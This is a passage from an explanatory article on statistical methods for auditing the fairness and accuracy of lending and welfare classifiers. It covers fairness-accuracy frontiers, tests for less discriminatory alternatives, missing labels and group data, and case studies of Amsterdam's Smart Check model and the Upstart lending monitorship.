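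The hospital would come under Title VI of the same act if it received federal funds. Individuals have not been able to sue for disparate impact under Title VI since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, so enforcement depends on the agencies that provide the money. In January 2025, Auerbach and colleagues suggested that the Department of Health and Human Services could use their test in its enforcement. Disparate impact under Title VI rests on agency regulations, and the Justice Department removed it from its own in December 2025, so this kind of enforcement is now less secure.

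The federal consumer finance regulator has also dropped disparate impact from its equal credit rules, and the federal employment agencies are abandoning their guidelines on selection procedures. But agencies cannot repeal statutes, and the October 2026 draft of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* still describes the Title VII test as current law. Lenders can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Evidence of a better model may therefore count for more in a private lawsuit or a state case than with a federal regulator.

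### Testing against every possible rule

When the test finds no improvement, the auditor cannot tell whether none exists, the sample was too small or the search was poor. Auerbach and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in large samples if the search is certain to find an improvement eventually. They also formulate searches for the best linear classifier as exact optimisation problems, but only conjecture that these searches meet that condition.

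Liu and Molinari avoid the search by estimating the whole fairness-accuracy frontier, as defined in *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura, 2026). Each possible rule can be plotted by its error rates in group 0 and group 1. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule reduces either error rate, or the difference between them, without increasing another of these three quantities.

The set of achievable points is convex, because a decision-maker can toss a coin between two rules and get the average of their results. In the earlier example, no weighted sum could select classifier B, which had an error of 0.13 and a gap of 0.12. A coin toss between A and C does better on both, with an error of 0.125 and a gap of at most 0.11. Few banks would want to decide loans by coin toss, but the rules on the edge of the set don't need one when applicants' features vary smoothly.

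A set without dents can be described completely by how far it extends in each direction. To find its edge in one direction, give the errors in the two groups weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ and choose the decision with the smaller expected weighted error for each person. For ordinary classification errors, the rule approves a person with features $x$ when

$$\sum_{g} w_g \frac{P(Y=0, A=g \mid x)}{P(A=g)} < \sum_{g} w_g \frac{P(Y=1, A=g \mid x)}{P(A=g)}$$

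The left side is the cost of approving somebody who would default, and the right side is the cost of refusing somebody who would repay. Changing the weights moves the rule along the edge. With a negative weight, the rule makes extra errors in one group to bring its error rate closer to the other's. *Algorithm Design* shows that reducing accuracy for both groups to gain fairness is justified only when the features are "group skewed", which roughly means that one group has the higher error rate even under the rule that suits it best.

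To test a particular classifier, Liu and Molinari compare the set of achievable group error rates with the set that would improve on the classifier. If the classifier's error rates are 0.30 for one group and 0.20 for the other, for example, rates of 0.25 and 0.18 would be an improvement, but 0.25 and 0.10 would not, because the difference between the groups would grow from 0.10 to 0.15. If a straight line can separate the two sets, the classifier is on the frontier. If the data rule out every such line, a less discriminatory alternative exists.

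The analyst has to estimate the probabilities in the formula, and errors in them could distort the frontier. The 2025 version of the paper uses debiased machine learning, which allows flexible models for these probabilities and corrects the estimated frontier so that small errors in the models have little effect on it. Liu and Molinari also reexamined algorithms for hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate. This agrees with the direct test's result.

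The approach has two restrictions that matter for audits. Auerbach and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of the theory did not cover limits such as the hospital's cap of 3% of patients. It also measured fairness only as a difference in the same errors that defined accuracy, so an auditor could not use it for demographic parity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* removes the second restriction by adding the fairness gap as a third dimension. It also covers cases where some people's outcomes are missing. Its software was still under development in October 2026.

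### Error along the frontier falls unevenly

A developer who aims for a point on the frontier will miss it because training data are finite. Fallah and colleagues work out how large the miss will be when a single linear model predicts a number, such as a future cost, for two groups. The developer chooses how much weight to give each group's squared error, and unfairness is the difference between the two errors.

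Their most useful result for an auditor is that a tiny overall loss can hide a large shift between groups. An invented example with one feature shows how. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of the feature in group 0 and by 3 in group 1, the feature has an average square of 1 in both groups, and the developer weights the groups equally. The best shared slope is 2, and sharing it costs each group an extra squared error of 1 compared with having its own model. Now suppose that, by chance, the average square in the group 0 sample is 1.2. Even if the developer knew both groups' true slopes, the fitted slope would be

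$$\frac{1.2 \times 1 + 1 \times 3}{1.2 + 1} \approx 1.91$$

The extra error falls to 0.83 in group 0 and rises to 1.19 in group 1, while the average of the two rises by less than 1%. The developer intended equal treatment but would see almost no sign of this disparity in the overall loss.

The shift happens because the two groups need different slopes. It grows with the difference between those slopes and adds to the ordinary error in estimating each one. Fallah and colleagues prove that, when the developer doesn't know how the features are distributed, no method can improve on ordinary least squares by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Part of a developer's distance from the frontier may therefore come from a shortage of data rather than a bad choice of method.

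The remedy depends on what the developer already knows. A lender that knows the characteristics of all its applicants should collect more repayment records from the group that matters more to its objective or has noisier outcomes. A lender that doesn't know these characteristics, and whose groups differ a lot, should collect a similar number of records from each group.

They also bound the distance between the intended and actual errors at every point on the frontier at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many records from each group. The exact results are for linear models, but an approximation for logistic regression shows the same shift between groups.

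### Choosing between the range and a direct test

These methods suit different audits:

| | What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs from the audited model | What a positive finding provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible range | Is the model clearly worse than a reference network? | Its accuracy and gap, with their sampling errors | A specific better classifier |
| Test of Auerbach and colleagues | Can a given search find a model that is better by stated margins? | Its decision on every test record | A search method that finds better models |
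| Test of Liu and Molinari | Could any rule that uses these features do better? | Its decision on every record | Evidence that a better rule exists |

All three need records with known outcomes and groups, and none needs access to the model's internal workings. The range requires the least information from the developer, because two published numbers and a sample size may be enough if they describe the same population. It also takes the least computation when there are many models to judge, since the auditor computes it only once. The test of Auerbach and colleagues must be repeated for each audited model, with a candidate trained for each split. On the Jigsaw comments, where one network takes about five hours to train, seven splits would take roughly 36 hours, compared with 16 for the range.

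The direct test is also stricter, because at margins of zero or more the candidate must be more accurate in each group, not only overall.

The direct test compares the two models person by person, which can make it much more sensitive, but it uses part of the data to find a candidate. An auditor who has already used the range can skip that search. If a model is above the range, the reference model at a particular setting serves as the candidate, and the auditor can run only the paired comparison on fresh data.

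In the earlier worked audit, classifier Q had an accuracy of 0.830 and a gap of 0.240, and setting B of the reference model had 0.863 and 0.130. The flag on Q disappeared once the auditor allowed for a choice among 20 settings. Suppose the auditor now collects 2,000 new records, 1,200 from one group and 800 from the other, and sees the same results. Suppose also that B is ahead by 0.033 in both groups and that the two classifiers disagree about 15% of people. The standard errors of the accuracy difference are then

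$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.033^2}{1200}} \approx 0.011 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.033^2}{800}} \approx 0.014$$

The p-values for the two accuracy comparisons are about 0.002 and 0.008, and the p-value for the gap is far smaller. The largest is 0.008, so the auditor can conclude that B improves on Q. The 20 settings no longer matter, because the auditor chose B before seeing the new records. With a single fixed rival, the auditor also has no random split to exploit, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies.

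If the auditor had started with 2,000 records and no candidate, they would have used half of the records to search for one. A candidate as good as B would then be tested on only 400 people from the smaller group, and the largest p-value would be about 0.044. That is above the 0.025 that the median rule requires, so if this were the typical split, the audit would not flag Q.

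## What changes when the classifier is already in use?

The methods described so far assume that the auditor knows everyone's group and true outcome, that the records are accurate, and that the people in them resemble the people the classifier will be used on next. They also assume that somebody can train models on the data. A benchmark dataset can nominally meet these conditions, but a bank or a city government often cannot. Most remedies widen the auditor's margins or require an assumption that is hard to check.

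### Guessing who belongs to which group

When a lender has no record of its applicants' race, an auditor can predict it with a model, but the model's mistakes distort the measured gap. Suppose a bank approves 45 of 100 people in one group and 35 of 100 in another, a demographic parity gap of 0.10. A model predicts group membership correctly for 90 people in each group. If its mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the approval rates for the predicted groups are 44% and 36%, and the gap appears to be 0.08. With a model that is 80% accurate in each group, the gap appears to be 0.06.

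Mistakes related to the decisions can do more damage. Suppose the model puts ten approved people from the second group in the first and ten refused people from the first group in the second, perhaps because it relies on income. It is still right 90% of the time, but the approval rates now appear to be 55% and 25%, a gap of 0.30.

So 90% accuracy in predicting groups is not a safe threshold in general, even though it gave mostly sound ranges in the tests by Taufiq and colleagues. Their correction, described earlier, uses 50 records with known groups to estimate the difference between the gap measured with predicted groups and the true gap.

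The auditor bootstraps the 50 records, calculating both the true gap and the gap between predicted groups in each resample and subtracting one from the other. If the predictions are perfect, the difference is zero in every resample and the correction adds no uncertainty. Computing a separate interval for each gap and subtracting those would leave a wide interval even with perfect predictions, because it would not account for both gaps coming from the same people.

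The correction helps more when the group predictions are more accurate. In the example with approval rates of 45% and 35%, the 50 known records alone would give a margin of about ±0.27 under the normal approximation. Adding 2,500 records with predicted groups reduces it to about ±0.21 with 90% accurate predictions and about ±0.12 with 98% accurate ones. The guaranteed confidence level of these corrected margins is also only 90%. With 200 known records and no predictions, the margin would be about ±0.14. An auditor with a mediocre prediction model might therefore do better to ask another 150 people which group they belong to.

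Those people also have to be a random sample. If mostly approved applicants answer the question, the correction will be wrong for everyone else. The predictions may be too poor to use for some groups. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a US law firm's outside review of an online lending platform, estimated applicants' groups but left out American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants because the estimates were not reliable enough.

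### People whose outcome nobody sees

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The invented bank from the opening table approved 78 of 100 people in group 0, of whom 72 repaid, and 45 of 100 in group 1, of whom 40 repaid. Its accuracy among approved applicants is 91%, but its true accuracy is 85.5%, because it refused 18 people who would have repaid. Without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, the bank can only narrow its accuracy to between 72% and 94% in group 0 and between 40% and 95% in group 1.

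Nobody knows how many of the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. This affects the equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps, but not the demographic parity gap, which depends only on decisions.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that an auditor can sometimes prove that a better rule exists even when some outcomes are missing. The auditor fills in every missing outcome with the audited rule's own decision, so anyone it refused counts as a defaulter. This is the most favourable assumption for the audited rule when comparing it with a rival, because the audited rule is counted as correct wherever the two disagree about someone whose outcome is missing. If the rival still performs better, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

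Suppose a rival classifier rejects four of the six defaulters the bank approved in group 0 and one of the five it approved in group 1, and otherwise makes the same decisions as the bank. The rival is more accurate in both groups, and its gap is 0.30 instead of 0.33. The auditor can be sure of this because the five people on whom the decisions differ all received loans, so the bank knows that they defaulted.

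A second rival also approves the ten people in group 1 whom the bank wrongly refused. It is even more accurate and its gap is only 0.20, but the auditor cannot prove that it is better because the method counts all ten as defaulters. When the audited rule also determines whose outcomes the auditor can see, the method can confirm gains from refusing more people but not from approving more. This is a serious weakness because the usual complaint about a lender is that it refuses too many people in one group.

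The paper extends this comparison from one rival to every possible rule. It reduces the search to an optimisation over two numbers. If the result is positive, it is the largest accuracy gain that any rule can guarantee to both groups without widening the gap. The calculation produces a rule that achieves this gain without using group membership. If the result is zero, some pattern of missing outcomes would put the audited rule on the fairness-accuracy frontier, but this doesn't show that the rule is actually on the frontier.

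These results cover yes-or-no outcomes, ordinary classification accuracy and the demographic parity gap. They also require data on both people who repaid and people who defaulted for practically every combination of features. A bank with a strict cut-off fails this condition because nobody below the cut-off gets a loan. A bank whose loan officers often disagree comes closer to meeting it. As of October 2026, the statistical test for this method was still in progress, so an auditor with a finite sample could not yet attach a confidence level to the result.

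An auditor can learn more by assuming that outcomes are missing at random. This means that, among people with the same recorded features, those whose outcomes are visible are no more or less likely to repay than the rest. Everyone must also have some chance of being visible. The auditor then gives more weight to people who were unlikely to be seen:

$$\mathrm{acc}(h) = E\left[\frac{Z \cdot \mathbb{1}\{h(X)=Y\}}{\pi(X)}\right]$$

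Here $Z$ is 1 if a person's outcome is visible and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(X)$ is the probability that the outcome is visible for someone with features $X$. A person who received a loan but had only a 25% chance of getting it counts four times. With this assumption, the paper can estimate the whole frontier for any measure of accuracy and fairness.

The assumption fails if loan officers act on something that isn't in the records, such as an impression from an interview. A bank can make it true by lending to some applicants at random. Suppose its rule would refuse 1,000 people, but it lends to 50 of them chosen by lottery, of whom nine repay and 41 default. The bank would estimate that 180 of the 1,000 would have repaid, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 290.

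Relman Colfax faced the same problem at Upstart. The training data covered only loans that Upstart had approved and applicants had accepted. If an earlier model had wrongly refused a reliable borrower, that mistake didn't count towards the error of the current model or any alternative. The reviewers considered it impractical to simulate how refused applicants would have performed.

### When the records are wrong

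Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if people recorded the outcomes unfairly. In the earlier policing example, the records showed offences by 40% of one group and 20% of the other, although both groups offended at the same rate. If that rate was 40%, two classifiers would compare as follows:

| | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
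| Reproduces the records | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Identifies every offender | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Closing the gap lowers accuracy against the records by 10 percentage points. But the fairer classifier predicts what actually happened more accurately, so the trade-off comes entirely from the records. An auditor who required 95% accuracy against the records would rule out the only classifier that predicts every outcome correctly.

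*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark that compares ten fairness methods on six tabular datasets, uses dual-label evaluation to address this problem. The researcher trains a method on biased labels, as would happen in practice, then scores it on both those labels and a second, less biased set. If the method loses accuracy only on the biased labels, the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy was at least partly due to the labels.

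Most organisations have only one set of labels, so an auditor would have to pay for the second, but a small random sample may be enough. The correction for missing groups adapts prediction-powered inference, a technique statisticians developed for data in which most of the true outcomes are missing. An auditor can use the same technique here. The auditor could ask experts to re-examine 300 randomly chosen cases, measure how accuracy against their labels differs from accuracy against the records, and apply that difference to the full dataset. If the experts disagree with the records in 10% of cases, the difference has a margin of error of at most about ±0.04.

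The experts may have their own biases, and they can correct only the errors they can find. They could check a welfare application for errors, but they could not discover an unreported offence by reviewing police files.

### When the population changes

A permissible range describes the population that supplied the calibration data. If repayment in group 1 of the invented bank fell from 50% to 40%, the bank's demographic parity gap would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, even if the bank treated repayers and defaulters as before. Its accuracy would also rise, from 0.855 to 0.86. An auditor who compared the new gap with the old range could blame the classifier for a change in the applicants.

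The auditor can recompute the range without training a new reference model. The upper end is valid for any classifier, so the auditor can run the old reference model on recent records and calculate new confidence bounds. If the old model is now further from the trade-off curve, the audit will miss some suboptimal models, but it won't wrongly flag more models as a result. The lower end needs a new guess at the optimality gap, which means training additional networks on recent data.

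Recent outcomes are harder to get. A borrower who takes out a five-year loan today may not finish repaying it until 2031. In the meantime, the auditor can track the demographic parity gap but cannot yet measure the classifier's accuracy on new applicants.

Relman Colfax tested whether an accuracy comparison between two models holds on later loans. It trained both models on about four years of Upstart loans from before December 2018, and the second model reduced the disparity for Black borrowers. It scored both with Upstart's own measure of prediction error, which it kept confidential. On held-out loans from the same years, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of five subsets.

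This suggests that a range computed on old data can overstate how much accuracy a fairer model would lose in use. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of models and one later quarter. The reviewers also used loans up to early 2021 to decide which variables the fairer model should drop, so information from the later period leaked into that model.

### Auditing with predictions alone

An outside auditor may have no access to the training data or too little computing power to train a large network. The auditor can still obtain the upper end of the range, because even a poorly trained model can provide it. An auditor with a modest set of labelled records could use a small logistic regression, an older version of the classifier or an alternative that the developer rejected.

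An auditor who has only the classifier's decisions and each person's group and outcome can still build alternatives by changing some decisions at random. The invented bank refused 55 people in group 1, of whom 10 would have repaid. Approving 13 of the 55 at random would narrow the gap from 0.33 to 0.20 and lower the expected accuracy from 0.855 to about 0.81. The mitigation method in the opening example reached the same gap at 0.83 accuracy, so it did better than random approval.

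An auditor can refute a bank's claim that a gap of 0.20 is impossible at an accuracy of 0.80 by randomly changing some of the classifier's decisions. But the auditor can't use this method to show that the bank's own classifier is suboptimal, because its decisions are right more often than wrong in both groups, so every random change lowers accuracy on average. To find a model with a smaller gap at the same accuracy, the auditor needs more information about the applicants, such as the classifier's scores or the features on the application form. With the scores, the auditor could set a separate cut-off for each group.

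An auditor who sees only the classifier's decisions has no separately trained models from which to guess the optimality gap, so the only safe lower end is zero.

Getting even this much data can take a long time. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare fraud algorithms in several European countries, waited months or even years for comparable records from other agencies, but Amsterdam immediately handed over everything the reporters requested. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

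### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model was trained on historical data and uses 15 data points about each application. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city revised the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the city also brought in academics and consultants, chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

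Before the pilot, the city said the revised model treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. It also said the model was better than its staff at identifying applications worth investigating. The city planned to use the pilot to decide whether the new process was better for residents.

The pilot scored real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city found that the model was still not fair and effective, according to the Pulitzer Center's account of the joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city also gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants, so outsiders could check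 the work.

The city compared the model with its caseworkers rather than with the best model it could have built. This comparison made sense for deciding whether to use the model, because the realistic alternative was to keep the existing process. But the pilot's failure does not show that every model of this kind would have failed. Even if the pilot had succeeded, the model could still have been far from the trade-off curve.

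A permissible range computed before the pilot might not have warned the city either. Calibration data drawn from the same historical files would have had the same faults as the training data. If caseworkers had investigated some groups more thoroughly than others, for example, the files would record more problems for those groups, and both the model and the range would treat that difference as real. The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from those in the files.

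Unlike an analysis of old files, a pilot tests the model on current applicants, but it exposes them to the model's mistakes. A pilot can also have missing outcomes. Unless the city investigates a random sample of unflagged applications, it cannot know how many problems the model misses or whether it misses more in one group.

### Upstart and the price of accuracy

Upstart predicts default and early repayment for its lending partners, partly from data on borrowers' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, raised concerns that using education data could disadvantage communities of color. That December the three organisations agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

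The monitor measured disparities by the ratio of two groups' approval rates, as the four-fifths rule does, but set the threshold for investigation at 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022. The monitor then searched for alternative models by removing different combinations of variables and adjusting the training settings.

Two alternatives stood out. The monitor estimated their effects on approvals from a random sample of 100,000 applicants from the first quarter of 2021, and their effects on profit from 567,000 applicants from the same quarter:

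| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at least 0.90 |
| Change in loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, so they are biased against any model that disagrees with it. In a separate test of default prediction alone, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the current model did.

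The monitor based the acceptable amount of extra error on the uncertainty in the current model's error. Upstart had cross-validated the model, and the average error over five folds had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative whose error was within 10 points of the current model's should serve the business equally well. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished.

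Upstart rejected the 10-point standard, arguing that the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably inaccurate and that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The company compares two models on the same folds, calculates at least 15 paired differences and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance.

Upstart's method is statistically the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's interval includes the variation between easy and hard folds, which pairing removes, so a model that is reliably 4.8 points worse can still fall inside it. The interval also depends on the number of folds, which shouldn't determine how much accuracy loss a lender can accept. The monitor calculated that using 15 folds instead of five would shrink the interval to about 5 points, although it considered that figure too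 narrow because the repeated folds were not independent.

But a paired test doesn't show whether a loss matters. With enough data, it will detect a tiny increase in error, and a fairer model will then fail even if no investor would notice the difference. Fairer models often score somewhat worse because developers have optimised the current model for the measure used in the comparison. The final report of Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) warns that under a rule of strict equality lenders would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

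A lender could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose, then using a paired interval to check that the loss is below that limit. The negative accuracy margins in the test of Auerbach and colleagues work this way. For example, if Model 2's extra error of 4.8 points had a 95% interval from 3 to 7, the model would fail a test of strict equality but pass with a tolerance of 10 points. The tolerance would still need a justification. The monitor noted that some lenders already have one, because they keep using a model until its performance drops by a set amount, such as 5%. A lender that tolerates such a drop in its current model would find it hard to argue that the same drop makes a fairer model unusable.

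Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a new search method based on adversarial training. Citing operating costs, it planned to use this method to reduce approval disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well the method worked.

The review ended in March 2024 with the accuracy question unresolved. The safeguards for Upstart's confidential information made the outside review take much more time and labour than internal tests would have, and the model was out of date before the monitor finished analysing it.
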